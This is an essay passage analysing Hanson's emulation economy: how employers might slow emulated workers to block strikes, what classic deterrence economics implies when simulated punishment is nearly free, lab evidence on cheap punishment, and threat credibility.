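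The supervisor can also think between two of the workers' sentences. A half-second pause in their conversation lasts more than eight minutes in real time and nearly six days for her. She could read the first sentence, take legal advice and move the speaker to another machine before the second began. Running her at that speed for a week would cost as much as running her at human speed for 19 years, but the employer would seldom need to, because eight minutes at human speed is enough for most decisions. Software could also keep her paused until a worker mentioned a strike.

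Running the workers at different speeds would separate them. If one ran at human speed and another at a thousandth of that, a ten-second remark from the slower one would take almost three hours to reach the faster one. They could still exchange letters, but the faster one would have to wait most of a day for a reply that took the slower one a minute to write.

If everyone slows down equally, though, the workers can still talk just as much per hour of their own lives. A strike that takes three months of talk to organize at human speed still takes three months of their lives, and the employer still gets only three months' work from each of them before it happens. But those three months now last 250 years by the clock. The delay is as good as preventing the strike for an employer that plans to sell the firm in ten years, but it doesn't help one that wants as many finished ledgers as possible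 from each worker before the strike.

### Speed and power in Hanson's economy

In Hanson's economy, an emulation's speed depends mostly on its job and what it can afford. Managers and programmers run fast. Emulations who talk to each other benefit from sharing a speed, so speeds cluster at a few standard levels, each about eight times faster than the one below. Faster emulations have higher status, and the levels become social classes. Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible than today, partly because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and give sensitive posts to short-lived copies of trusted people.

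Hanson thinks giving every emulation one vote would work badly, presumably because a candidate could make a million supporters just before an election. Weighting votes by speed would prevent this, since two copies at half speed would have the same number of votes as one at full speed. Hanson considers this feasible, although it would require intrusive monitoring. But an employer could then reduce its workers' voting power by slowing them down. A million workers at speed 0.001 would have 1,000 votes between them, the same as one supervisor at speed 1,000. Using each voter's average speed over several years would make this harder, as would a legal minimum speed.

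Slowed workers would also have trouble finding allies. *The Ghosts Of Em* compares slow retirees to ghosts, who have little wealth or influence and react slowly to events. People can talk to them with some trouble, but usually do better to ignore them. Hanson was describing emulations who slowed down to save money, but an outsider trying to help the bookkeeper would face the same delays. A journalist who asked her ten short questions, one after another, might wait a week for the answers.

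*The Future of Slavery* argues that fewer emulations would fall into slavery if those who could no longer afford full speed could slow down and remain free. Running slowly is better than being owned, but a free person who gets ten minutes of subjective time a week cannot do much to defend her freedom if somebody challenges it.

Much smaller differences in speed can matter in a long dispute. Sotala notes that a mind running 10% faster than another gains more than an extra month every year. Both sides in a wage negotiation would therefore have a reason to pay for more speed, even if their efforts cancelled out. This may be part of why Hanson lists overly fast emulations among the likely market failures. Workers paid little more than the cost of their hardware probably couldn't buy as much speed as their employers.

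### How much money slowing saves

Slowing reduces the cost of computing but not the cost of memory. If computing for one emulation at human speed costs k dollars an hour and storing its brain state costs m, then at a speed factor of s the total hourly cost is

k × s + m.

Once s falls to m/k, storage costs as much as computing, and halving the speed again saves only a quarter of the total. Hanson used AI Impacts' figures to estimate that this happens at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. By any of these estimates, storage for an emulation slowed a thousandfold would cost at most 0.1% as much as computing, so the cost of storage would hardly affect an employer who slowed its workers that much.

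Those estimates look low beside the cheapest brain model considered earlier, which needs 10^15 operations a second and costs about $24,000 a year to run. A brain has roughly 10^15 connections, and storing one byte for each would take a thousand terabytes. If storing a terabyte costs $5 a year, storage would add $5,000 a year. Slowing the bookkeeper a thousandfold would then cut her computing cost by 99.9% but her total cost by only 83%. If her brain needed 10^18 operations a second, computing would cost so much more that her total cost would also fall by almost 99.9%. Either way, an employer who slowed her for political reasons would also save money.

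### What union elections show about delay

Nobody has slowed a human workforce, but employers often benefit when more time passes between workers' request for a union and the vote on it. Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, says in Labor Notes' *New Rule Speeds Unionization Votes, Say Organizers* that delay lets an employer fire another worker or hold five more compulsory meetings. Firing someone for organizing is illegal in the United States, but winning the job back can take years.

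Some of the best evidence comes from the Canadian province of British Columbia, where unions could at first win recognition by collecting enough signed membership cards. The province introduced compulsory votes in 1984 and returned to cards in 1993. Riddell (2004), in *Union Certification Success under Voting versus Card-Check Procedures*, found that unions' success rate fell by 19 percentage points under compulsory votes and recovered by about as much afterwards. Employers' opposition was also twice as effective when there was a vote. However, a vote differs from a card count in ways other than timing, such as the secrecy of the ballot.

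In *Labor Law Reform and the Role of Delay in Union Organizing*, Campolieti, Riddell and Slinn (2007) examined how delay affected union organizing in British Columbia and Ontario. Longer delays lowered unions' chances where the law set no time limit or set one that employers and officials often missed. Enforced limits, combined with quick hearings on complaints of unfair practices, seemed to remove much of the disadvantage.

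In the United States, unions won 87% of elections held 11 to 15 days after the request, but only 58% of those held after 36 to 40 days, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis reported by The Daily Signal. But employers may see little point in fighting over the date when a union has overwhelming support, so the quick elections may have been easier for unions to win regardless of timing.

A better test came in April 2015, when the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections, introduced a faster procedure. According to the Washington Examiner's *Unions get speedier elections, but not more wins under new rule*, the median wait fell from 38 days to 24 in the first year, and from 64 to 34 where the board had to order an election. Unions' win rate went from 66% to 65%. The gap in the Bloomberg Government figures is a little over one percentage point per day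 of delay. If delay alone explained it, cutting 14 days should have raised the win rate by about 16 points. The number of election requests barely changed (2,141 before and 2,144 after), so an increase in weaker campaigns probably didn't hide a large benefit.

The Hill's *NLRB rules sped up union elections by 38 percent* also reports that unions won 82% of the 62 elections held within two weeks, although their overall success rate stayed at around 67%. This again suggests that the higher win rate in fast elections comes mostly from which elections happen quickly. A law review article, *NLRB Elections*, had argued that modestly shorter waits were unlikely to help unions much.

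Results from later years fit better with the idea that faster elections help unions. Bloomberg Law's *Union Elections Took Longer in 2020, but Virus Not Only Factor* found that between 2013 and 2020 unions did best in the years when the faster rules were fully in force and the median wait was 23 or 24 days. They won about 75% of elections in 2019 and 70% in 2020. By then the board had adopted a slower procedure. Smith (2019), in *NLRB Rule Gives Employers More Time Before Union Elections*, reported that it would begin in April 2020, but the pandemic postponed it to the end of May. The pandemic also makes the 2020 win rate hard to interpret. The board restored most of the faster procedure in 2023 but may change it again. It gained a third Republican member in 2026 and, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*, is likely to rethink many union-friendly rulings.

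On this evidence, a few weeks' delay hurts unions somewhat, but probably much less than the raw comparison suggests. The evidence applies only loosely to emulations, because human workers still live through the delay. They can use the extra weeks to talk, and the employer can use them to wear the workers down. Slowing emulations would give the employer plenty of time to remove a leader but very little to change anyone's mind, since a worker who experiences only ten minutes a week cannot attend five more meetings.

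Election data also don't cover the stage when slowing would do the most damage. Labor Notes says that American unions often wait until at least 60% of the workers have signed before requesting a vote. Much of the persuading is over by then, but an employer could slow emulations before a second one has signed.

### Work that cannot wait

A slowed workforce produces less in every clock hour. The employer can use the spare hardware to run more copies, and a thousand bookkeepers at 0.001 of human speed do as much work in a week as one at human speed. This is fine for work that comes in ten-minute pieces, but a set of accounts that takes one person eight hours would take 333 days. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, so the firm's customers might be out of business before their accounts were finished.

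Hanson therefore expects working emulations to run faster than a thousandth of human speed. Emulations in that economy typically run at a thousand times human speed, so an employer could make its workers a thousand times slower than most others by slowing them to human speed. But their output per clock hour would fall a thousandfold unless the employer added copies, and urgent work would be late even then.

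Running emulations at different speeds would hinder teamwork as well as strikes. A bookkeeper who needs to ask the sales office about an odd payment can't do so sensibly if each answer takes hours to reach her. Transcribers who never need to speak to each other would be easier to separate.

An employer could try slowing the workers only when they were off duty, but they could still talk at work, where some conversation is part of the job. The bookkeeper would also need to rest before her next shift, and at a speed factor of 0.001, 12 subjective hours of sleep and leisure would take 500 days. Hanson instead expects employers to run leisure faster than work, so that workers get back to their desks sooner. This could help the workers organize. If they ran eight times faster than their supervisor in the evenings, they would have eight hours to talk for every hour she had to respond.

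An employer that controls the virtual office has simpler ways to prevent organizing than slowing its workers. It could block private messages, or do most of its work with copies that start each morning from the same saved state and end that night, as many firms in Hanson's economy would. Slowing makes the most sense where workers have a right to talk to each other but no right to run at a particular speed.

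### Copies that act alike without talking

Copies of one person might not need to talk to each other to organize. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that copies with identical and stable motives could solve collective action problems even without laws to enforce agreements. A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain if enough people acted, but each person is better off leaving it to others or is afraid of acting alone.

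Suppose a successful strike would be worth 10 units of welfare to each striker, and a failed one would cost each striker 50. If the chance that enough others join is p, striking is worthwhile when

10 × p > 50 × (1 − p),

which means that p has to be above about 83%. A worker surrounded by strangers would rarely be that confident without long discussions. But if the bookkeeper's colleagues are copies made from her that morning, and they have all just read the same notice about pay, her own anger is good evidence of theirs. They could all stop work within a second of each other without exchanging a word. Slowing might even help, because copies that live only ten minutes in a week have had little time to grow apart.

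Her hesitation would be equally good evidence that the other copies were hesitating, so they could also all fail to strike. The employer can also learn in advance what copies will do. Shulman describes using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software to find out where their loyalties lie. An employer could run one copy, show it the notice about pay, and avoid using that saved state if the copy walked out. Shulman also suggests regularly replacing copies with fresh ones from the same state so that their values do not drift. These methods mostly give the advantage to whoever chooses the saved state. Shulman's examples include a loyal police force and bureaucracy that could support either a liberal democracy or a permanent dictatorship.

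Testing would also discourage strikes that employers failed to predict. Hanson expects emulations to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, and to suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happens. A bookkeeper who felt a sudden urge to lead a strike might conclude that her employer was testing her, and go back to work.

Shulman's argument extends to groups of copies willing to die for shared aims. Some people might accept deletion if a nearly identical copy would continue their projects. Threatening to delete such workers would not frighten them much, though an employer could still threaten them with pain. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson separates Shulman's general claim that evolution favours groups with shared values from the narrower claim that emulations can form such groups especially easily. A silent strike requires only the narrower claim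 to be true, and only for a few minutes.

Copies outside the employer's control might help slowed emulations more than silent agreement would. Hanson expects the copies of one original person to form a clan whose members trust each other more than identical twins do, and he expects these clans to handle labour negotiations. If the bookkeeper's clan had members elsewhere, they would still run at full speed after the employer slowed her. They could notice that her letters had become rare and refuse to supply the employer with more copies.

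### What a slowed mind loses

The bookkeeper cannot feel herself slow down, but she can still lose a great deal. After a month of her life at a speed factor of 0.001, 83 years have passed outside. Any biological friends she had are probably dead, and emulated friends at ordinary working speeds have had more than 80,000 subjective years to forget her. A one-year contract runs out in under nine hours of her time. If she pays for her storage monthly, a bill comes due every 44 minutes of her time, and she could miss enough payments during a long night's sleep to lose everything.

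Slowing could also make her richer, at least on paper. Any savings that grew with an economy doubling every month would double every 44 minutes of her life. But she would need someone honest to manage the money, and could not check on them often.

Her remaining life might be much shorter too. Suppose there is a chance r each clock year that a war, a bankruptcy or a hardware failure destroys her and all her backups. If r stays constant, she can expect to last 1/r clock years, and her expected subjective lifetime is

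s/r

years. With a 1% chance each year, she can expect another century at human speed but only about five weeks at a speed factor of 0.001. Hanson thinks the whole era of emulations may last just a year or two of clock time, in which case she would have less than a day. Anyone who thinks subjective time is what counts should regard this as taking away nearly all of her life. By clock time she loses none of it, which is another reason to find clock time an odd measure of how well someone's life has gone.

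Hanson expects retired emulations to choose to slow down because running slowly is very cheap, even though it leaves them more exposed to the collapse of the civilization that runs them. A retiree who knows this risk may reasonably prefer a few slow weeks to no life at all. The bookkeeper could have afforded to keep running at full speed, but her employer slowed her to keep her from talking to her colleagues.

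## Deterrence when severe punishment is nearly free

An employer would easily notice a strike, but it might never notice that a bookkeeper had altered an entry and sent the difference to a friend. It could check every ledger, which is expensive, or check very few and punish cheating very harshly. Economists have debated the second option since the 1960s, mostly in the context of fines and prison.

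### Becker's model

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from anything else they could do with their time. Suppose an offence brings the bookkeeper a gain of Y, her employer catches and punishes her with probability p, and the punishment is as bad for her as losing f. Her expected utility is

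p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much she cares about each outcome. If every unit matters to her equally, which economists call being risk neutral, this comes to Y − p × f. She then cheats only if the gain is larger than the probability of punishment times its severity.

Suppose a false entry is worth as much to her as avoiding 90 hours alone in the cell. A 50% chance of 200 hours has an expected severity of 100 hours, so she won't make the entry if she believes the threat. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years, has the same expected severity and deters her just as well. But if the firm has 10,000 ledgers a month and each costs $50 to check, checking half of them costs $250,000 a month, while checking one in a thousand costs $500.

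The longer sentence doesn't cost the employer more on average. On the lowest estimate of the computing a brain needs, 200 hours cost $548 and 100,000 hours cost $274,000, but the employer would impose the longer sentence 1/500 as often. Each false entry costs the employer an average of $274 in punishment under either policy, and if nobody cheats it pays nothing. Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy is to lower the probability of punishment almost to zero and raise the sanction to match.

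A state can follow this policy with ordinary prisons too, up to a point. Polinsky and Shavell's (1999) *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* gives the example of a state that imprisons 30% of offenders for four years. If it imprisons 24% of them for five years instead, the average is still 1.2 years per offender, so deterrence and the cost of prisons stay the same, but the state spends less on policing. It can keep saving money this way until it reaches the longest sentence available, which is 30 years in this example.

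An emulation could serve a far longer sentence than that. Its controller could also make the punishment more intense without making it longer. Pain takes almost no extra computing, so an hour of agony costs about the same as an hour in an empty room, and the added severity is nearly free even at 2026 prices.

Detection might also be cheap, which would weaken the case for extreme sanctions. Becker calculated that better police technology lowers the optimal level of punishment, and suggested that this might explain why punishments became milder as policing improved. An employer that could cheaply log and check everything its bookkeepers did would have little reason to impose 11-year sentences. It would still struggle to detect activity on other people's machines, such as the misuse of a stolen copy, or to tell whether an oversight was deliberate.

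### Marginal deterrence

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, objected that extreme sanctions for small offences encourage large ones. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. The incentive to stop at the lesser offence is called marginal deterrence.

Marginal deterrence requires each extra dollar stolen to add at least as much to the expected punishment as to the expected gain. If the employer catches one thief in a thousand, the thief keeps an extra dollar 999 times out of 1,000, so that dollar has to make the punishment worse by the equivalent of losing $999. The sanction for stealing $5,000 would have to be as bad as losing about $5 million. Few people have that much money to lose, and a human life is too short for prison sentences to increase by many steps of this size.

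A controller has a wider range of punishments available. It could punish padding an invoice with a painful hour and emptying an account with a painful year, or make the second punishment more intense. Stigler also points out that a state can pursue serious offenders harder, which raises their expected punishment without a harsher sentence. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994), the best policy leaves some very minor acts legal. Even with a wider range, a controller that used its worst punishment for lateness would lose its marginal deterrence.

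Some evidence suggests that real offenders respond this way. California's three-strikes law, which took effect in 1994, set a sentence of 25 years to life for a third felony of any kind if the first two had been serious or violent. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, compared people who had committed the same offences in different orders, because the order affected whether the law applied to their next felony. The law reduced participation in crime by 20% among people facing a second strike and by 28% among those facing a third, but in the third-strike group the probability of committing a violent crime rose by nine percentage points. Some offenders also moved to neighbouring states with milder laws, which an emulation confined to its employer's hardware could not do.

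### Innocent people and the cost of suffering

Punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence, as Stigler notes, just as punishing the wrong workers weakens the incentive to work hard. With a 100,000-hour sentence, a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment for cheats and a two-in-ten-thousand chance for honest workers, honesty reduces the bookkeeper's expected punishment by only 80 hours. The false entry is worth 90 hours to her, so she has reason to make it. The employer could restore the original deterrence by raising the sentence to 125,000 hours. Each month, an average of two in every 10,000 honest bookkeepers would then begin a sentence of more than 14 years.

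An employer that checks only ten ledgers could spend $5,000 checking each one carefully and still save $200,000 a month compared with checking half of all its ledgers cheaply. Careful checks should prevent many mistakes, but probably not all. At a speed of one subjective year per minute, a 14-year sentence would end in 14 minutes, before anyone had time to read an appeal. Running the sentence more slowly or delaying it would leave more time for appeals. Becker later wrote that his approach should account for the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

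Even when every prisoner is guilty, the suffering is a cost, and the original model includes it. Becker assumes that society wants to minimize

D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O,

where O is the number of offences, D is the net damage they do, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishment. The multiplier b is zero for fines, because somebody else receives the money, and large for prisons, because others pay for guards and buildings. For torture it is close to one, since almost the entire cost falls on the victim. Tormenting an emulation would also have a multiplier close to one, so it would be nearly free only for the controller.

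Counting the suffering does not by itself rule out rare, extreme sanctions. Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers cheat whatever the penalty. Under the half-chance policy, 500 of them serve 200 hours each, for a total of 100,000 hours. Under the one-in-a-thousand policy, one of them serves all 100,000. Many people would think it worse to put all of this on one person, and Becker allows for a dislike of such inequality. The spread of punishments relative to their average is

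√((1 − p)/p),

which is 1 for the half chance and about 32 for the one-in-a-thousand chance. If society cares enough about that spread, moderate sanctions can be best. An employer that doesn't care about its workers' suffering can ignore both the total and the spread.

Becker also mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict if punishments are very harsh. Such refusals could restrain a state that used simulated torture, but probably not an employer that judged its own workers.

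### Attitudes to risk

In Becker's model, cutting the probability of a sanction and raising its severity by the same proportion deters risk-averse people more and risk-seeking people less, and has no effect on risk-neutral people.

Polinsky and Shavell connect these attitudes to what prison is like. If each year is harder to bear than the one before, doubling a sentence more than doubles the fear of it. In their example, a prisoner's total suffering is the square of the number of years served. With a 50% chance of a ten-year sentence, the expected suffering is 50. Lengthening the sentence by 20%, to twelve years, raises it to 72, but increasing the chance of punishment by 20%, to 60%, raises it only to 60.

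The opposite happens if the first year is the worst. Suppose it causes 200 units of suffering, through shock and humiliation, and each later year causes ten. The expected suffering from a 50% chance of ten years is then 145 units. Lengthening the sentence by a fifth, to twelve years, raises this to 155, while increasing the chance of punishment by a fifth, to 60%, raises it to 174. The bookkeeper would fit this example if she got used to her cell, as some prisoners seem to.

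For such a prisoner, cutting the chance of punishment from one half to one in a thousand would require a sentence of about 14,500 years to keep the same deterrence, compared with 5,000 years if every year were equally bad. With ordinary prisons, the cost of the extra years would be a good reason to keep sentences moderate, but cheap computing removes much of that reason. The calculation also assumes that the bookkeeper fears the 14,000th year as much as the second.

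### How much fear a longer sentence adds

Most people care less about a harm the further away it is. Polinsky and Riskind (2017), in *Deterrence and the Optimal Use of Prison, Parole, and Probation*, represent this with a constant discount rate r. Seen in advance, a sentence of T equally bad years starting now weighs as much as

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

undiscounted years. At 5% a year, a 30-year sentence weighs about 15.5 years and a 1,000-year sentence about 20. Even an endless sentence weighs no more than 1/r, which is 20 years at this rate. Criminals may discount much more steeply. Polinsky and Riskind cite an estimate of 30% a year, which would put the limit at about three years and four months.

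| Length of sentence | Weight in advance at 5% a year | Weight in advance at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.98 years | 0.86 years |
| 10 years | 7.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 30 years | 15.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 years | 19.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 years | 20.0 years | 3.3 years |

Discounting is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace detection with very long sentences. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a half chance of one year in the cell counts as 0.49 years, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying there forever counts as only 0.02. Lengthening the sentence cannot close that gap, because it is already endless. Discounting also makes marginal deterrence harder, since a bookkeeper who already expected to serve 100 years would hardly notice the threat of another 900.

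Making each year worse does not run into the same limit. If a year of pain is twice as bad, the figures in the table and the ceiling all represent twice as much suffering. To deter as well as the single year in the cell, the endless sentence would have to be about 24 times worse per year at odds of one in a thousand. A controller that wanted to create the most fear for a given amount of money would therefore make the punishment more intense rather than longer.

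Starting the punishment promptly also means offenders discount it less. At a 5% annual discount rate, a ten-year delay makes any sentence weigh 39% less. Polinsky and Riskind show that if offenders discount suffering faster than the state discounts its costs, the state should put the harshest part of a sentence first. However, dread can make a delayed punishment worse. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, argues in the 2017 review chapter *Deterrence* that it isn't irrational to want an unpleasant punishment over with. A bookkeeper facing a painful hour might find a month of waiting for it worse than the punishment itself.

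All of these weights assume that a year of punishment takes a year by the clock. At a speed factor of s, a sentence of T subjective years takes only T/s clock years. If the bookkeeper discounts by clock time, its weight becomes

s × (1 − e^(−rT/s)) / r.

If she experiences a year every minute, a 30-year sentence takes half an hour and weighs almost exactly 30 years, compared with 15.5 at human speed. A thousand-year sentence takes under 17 hours and weighs almost 1,000 years, 50 times as much as at human speed. Long sentences would become frightening again, and different lengths would again deter different offences. Slowing her down would have the opposite effect, since a year of punishment spread over a century would weigh only about ten weeks.

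If she discounts by subjective time, running the sentence faster doesn't change how much it deters her. The 30-year sentence still counts as 15.5 years and the 1,000-year sentence as 20, even if both are over by tomorrow.

Whether she discounts by clock time or by experienced time probably depends on why she discounts. She might give less weight to later years because events such as a rescue, a bankruptcy or a power failure could interrupt them. Those events happen in clock time, and few would happen within half an hour. She might also care less about her distant future because she expects to have become a very different person by then, and that depends on how much she lives through. If four percentage points of her 5% rate came from possible interruptions and one from expected changes in herself, a fast 1,000-year sentence would count for about as much as 100 undiscounted years. Studies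 of people at ordinary speed cannot separate these two parts of the rate.

### Evidence on certainty and severity

Research on actual crime mostly suggests that raising the chance of punishment deters more than making the punishment harsher. Durlauf and Nagin found very substantial evidence that certainty deters, but little evidence that greater severity has a strong effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 essay by Nagin, warns that even draconian punishment deters poorly if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. An employer who plans to check ten ledgers in 10,000 would probably face the same problem. Nagin's 2017 chapter suggests that certainty may matter more partly because getting caught brings censure from other people, whatever the sentence. These reviews are not independent, since Nagin wrote or helped write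 the work behind all of them.

Governments often lengthen sentences in response to crime, which makes it hard to measure how much severity deters. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, avoided this problem by studying 18th birthdays. In Florida, offences committed from that day on go to adult courts, which punish more harshly than juvenile courts. Since other things in a young person's life change more gradually, Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, using exact dates of birth and offence from all felony arrests in the state between 1995 and 2002. The odds of offending fell by about 2%, and they could rule out a fall of 11% or more.

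They then fitted an extended version of Becker's model to these results and concluded that making sentences 10% longer would reduce young people's offending by no more than about 1.3% (an elasticity of −0.13). The small drop in offending at 18 was also consistent with people having short time horizons and so seeing little difference between long and short sentences.

In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) found a similarly weak response to California's three-strikes law. They compared released offenders with two strikes to others who had stood trial for two strikeable offences but had only one strike. Lee and McCrary summarize the result as a reduction in crime of about 20% for an increase in expected sentences of at least 300%, which implies an elasticity of about −0.07.

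Other studies found much stronger effects. Lee and McCrary report that Steven Levitt's comparison of American states gave an elasticity of −0.40 for violent crime by juveniles. Levitt's data were annual, so some of that effect may have come from young people being unable to offend while in custody. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova studied a 2006 Italian clemency under which released prisoners would have to serve the rest of their old sentence if they committed another serious crime within five years. They estimated elasticities of −0.74 seven months after release and about −0.45 after a year. Those prisoners knew exactly how much extra time they faced, which may have made the threat more effective.

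These elasticities give very different answers about Becker's policy. Going from a half chance of 200 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 makes the sanction 500 times more severe and 500 times less likely. Lee and McCrary consider an elasticity of −0.25 for the probability of getting caught to be consistent with their results. If that held over such a large change, the lower probability would multiply offences by

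500^0.25 ≈ 4.7.

With their upper estimate for severity, the harsher sanction would multiply them by

500^(−0.13) ≈ 0.45,

so offences would roughly double. With Levitt's estimate of −0.40 for severity, offences would instead fall by about 60%. Neither figure is a forecast, because no study has examined anything close to a 500-fold change. Cambridge University Press' *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) adds that most researchers have looked at certainty, severity or speed separately, although severity may have very little effect when certainty is low.

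*How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (Van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, 2025), the newest major review, identifies 13 ways punishment could affect crime. Five would reduce crime and eight would increase it, and the evidence for many of the 13 is mixed or inconclusive.

The California and Florida studies examined longer prison sentences, mostly for people who had already been in trouble with the law. They did not vary how painful each year of punishment was. If offenders ignore long sentences mainly because they discount the later years, a short and agonizing punishment might deter them much better than a long sentence. If they ignore long sentences because they don't expect to get caught, making punishment more painful would add little deterrence.

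### What people do when punishing others is cheap

In Becker's policy, extreme sanctions are rare because the enforcer catches few people and deters the rest. Someone who can hurt others with almost no expense or effort may do so more often. Economists have tested how people respond to cheap punishment in laboratory games that use small amounts of money instead of pain.

Most of these experiments use a public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by keeping their own money and sharing what the others put in. After seeing what everyone contributed, members can pay to reduce each other's earnings.

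*Do Non-Strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?* (Anderson and Putterman, 2006) varied the price of punishing another player by taking their money. People bought more punishment when it was cheaper, and they bought some even though they could not gain from it later. *The Demand for Punishment* (Carpenter, 2007) also found that people bought less punishment as its price rose, as they do with most goods.

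Punishment also becomes cheaper when the same payment does more damage. In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2008) varied the damage from one to four times what the punisher paid. Contributions rose with the damage and were nearly complete at the highest level. When punishment did little damage, cooperation declined over time, and players ended up worse off than they would have been without punishment.

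Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Maintenance of Cooperation*, ran a similar experiment over the internet with more than 800 people in the Netherlands. Cooperation lasted only when punishment was cheap for the punisher and costly for the target. But earnings were lowest under those conditions, because players destroyed more money by punishing than they gained by cooperating. Nikiforakis and Normann got a different result, probably because their groups stayed together, so early punishment could raise earnings in later rounds, whereas Egas and Riedl's players kept meeting new people.

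When punishing is easy, people sometimes punish those who don't deserve it. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game in 16 cities. Punishing another player cost the target three times what it cost the punisher. In Boston and Melbourne, players rarely punished anyone who had contributed as much as they had or more. In Muscat and Athens, they punished generous contributors about as heavily as free riders, and cooperation suffered. Some of this was probably revenge by players who had been punished earlier. This kind of punishment was more common in places with a weaker rule of law and less disapproval of things like tax evasion.

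These results suggest that as the cost of hurting emulations fell, people would do it more often, and sometimes to emulations that had done nothing wrong. They are a better guide to how an angry owner or a thief would act than to how a firm would, since a firm would have to account for lost work and damaged workers. The games may also understate the danger, because a player who punished somebody unfairly could face revenge in the next round, while the bookkeeper could not punish her employer. On the other hand, many people who would take a few dollars from a stranger would refuse to torture someone, even if it cost them nothing.

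## Whether a threat is more believable when carrying it out costs almost nothing

A threat deters the bookkeeper only if she believes that her employer would carry it out. Cheap computing seems to help, since a threat to spend $24 on punishing her is easier to believe than a threat to spend $24,000. But a low cost only removes a reason not to punish her without giving the employer a reason to do it, and it may also make her doubt that obeying would keep her safe.

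### After a threat has failed

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) pointed out that people often threaten things they would rather not do, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. They hope never to have to do them, because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end." Once the bookkeeper has refused, punishing her cannot undo the refusal, and it uses up hardware and may ruin a good worker. A threat is credible if the employer would still have reason to carry it out at that point.

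In the simplest version of this game, the bookkeeper obeys or refuses, and if she refuses, the employer either punishes her or does nothing. Punishing her costs the employer c, including any lost work, and brings a later gain of r, perhaps because her colleagues become more obedient. The employer gets r − c if it punishes her and zero if it doesn't, so the threat is credible only if r is greater than c.

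Suppose nobody else will hear about the refusal, so that r is zero. She can safely refuse whether c is 100 or 1, because the employer would lose that amount by punishing her and gain nothing. If c is zero, the employer has no reason to prefer either choice, and a slight dislike of hurting people would be enough to stop it from punishing her.

When a punishment costs less, a weaker motive is enough for someone to carry it out. Suppose that out of 100 employers, 60 would pay nothing to get even with a defiant worker, 30 would pay up to $50, and 10 would pay up to $5,000. If a punishment costs $24,000, none of them will carry it out for revenge. If it costs $1,000, 10 will, and if it costs $24, 40 will.

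An employer that isn't vengeful can try to commit itself in advance by giving up some freedom of action, changing its own future payoffs, or manipulating risk (Slantchev 2014, *National Security Strategy*). It could install a program that starts the year in the cell as soon as the bookkeeper refuses. But if the employer can still switch the program off after she refuses, its reasons for not punishing her will also be reasons to switch it off.

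A bet with an outsider works better. If the employer has to pay the outsider $25 whenever it leaves a refusal unpunished, a $24 punishment becomes worth carrying out. The less the punishment costs, the smaller the bet needs to be. Schelling noticed that the victim can undermine such a bet by offering the outsider a small payment to cancel it. The bookkeeper could try this if she could get a message out.

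The gain r also depends on somebody remembering what the employer did. If the employer reloads the bookkeeper from a backup after every refusal, she never learns whether it carried out its last threat. It can bluff her each time, and punishing her does nothing for its reputation with her. If she suspects this, she has good reason to doubt the threat unless other workers are watching.

### Reputation

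Suppose an employer gains g in every period in which its workers fear it, and loses this for good if it ever lets a refusal go. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. Punishing a refusal costs c now and preserves future gains worth

δg + δ²g + δ³g + … = δg / (1 − δ),

so punishing pays when

δ ≥ c / (c + g).

If g is 10, δ has to be at least 0.91 when c is 100, but only at least 0.09 when c is 1. Most firms care enough about next month to meet either threshold, so a lower c matters most for threateners who may not be around for long. A thief might care about next month as much as this one but expect the police to recover the stolen emulations. In that case δ is the chance of still having them a month later. Carrying out the punishment is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 91% every month when c is 100, or at least 9% when c is 1.

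This calculation assumes that workers will go on fearing an employer that punishes. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another, and showed that the threat of punishment can fail to deter if the number of towns is finite. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, explain the argument step by step. Suppose 100 bookkeepers each receive one order, in turn, and then the firm closes. After the hundredth, the employer has nobody left to deter, so it won't punish her for refusing, and she refuses. The 99th knows that the hundredth will refuse whatever happens, so punishing the 99th would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first bookkeeper, so all 100 refuse and the employer punishes none of them.

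Selten thought that real people wouldn't behave like this, so he called it a paradox. The argument works as well for a cost of one cent as for $24,000, so making punishment cheaper doesn't resolve the paradox. The argument fails only if the cost is exactly zero, because then the employer loses nothing by punishing the last bookkeeper.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the paradox by adding a little doubt. Suppose the bookkeepers think there is a small probability p that their employer enjoys punishing people. An employer that doesn't enjoy it will then punish early refusals anyway, to keep the others guessing. When n bookkeepers are left, including the one deciding, she obeys if

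p > bⁿ.

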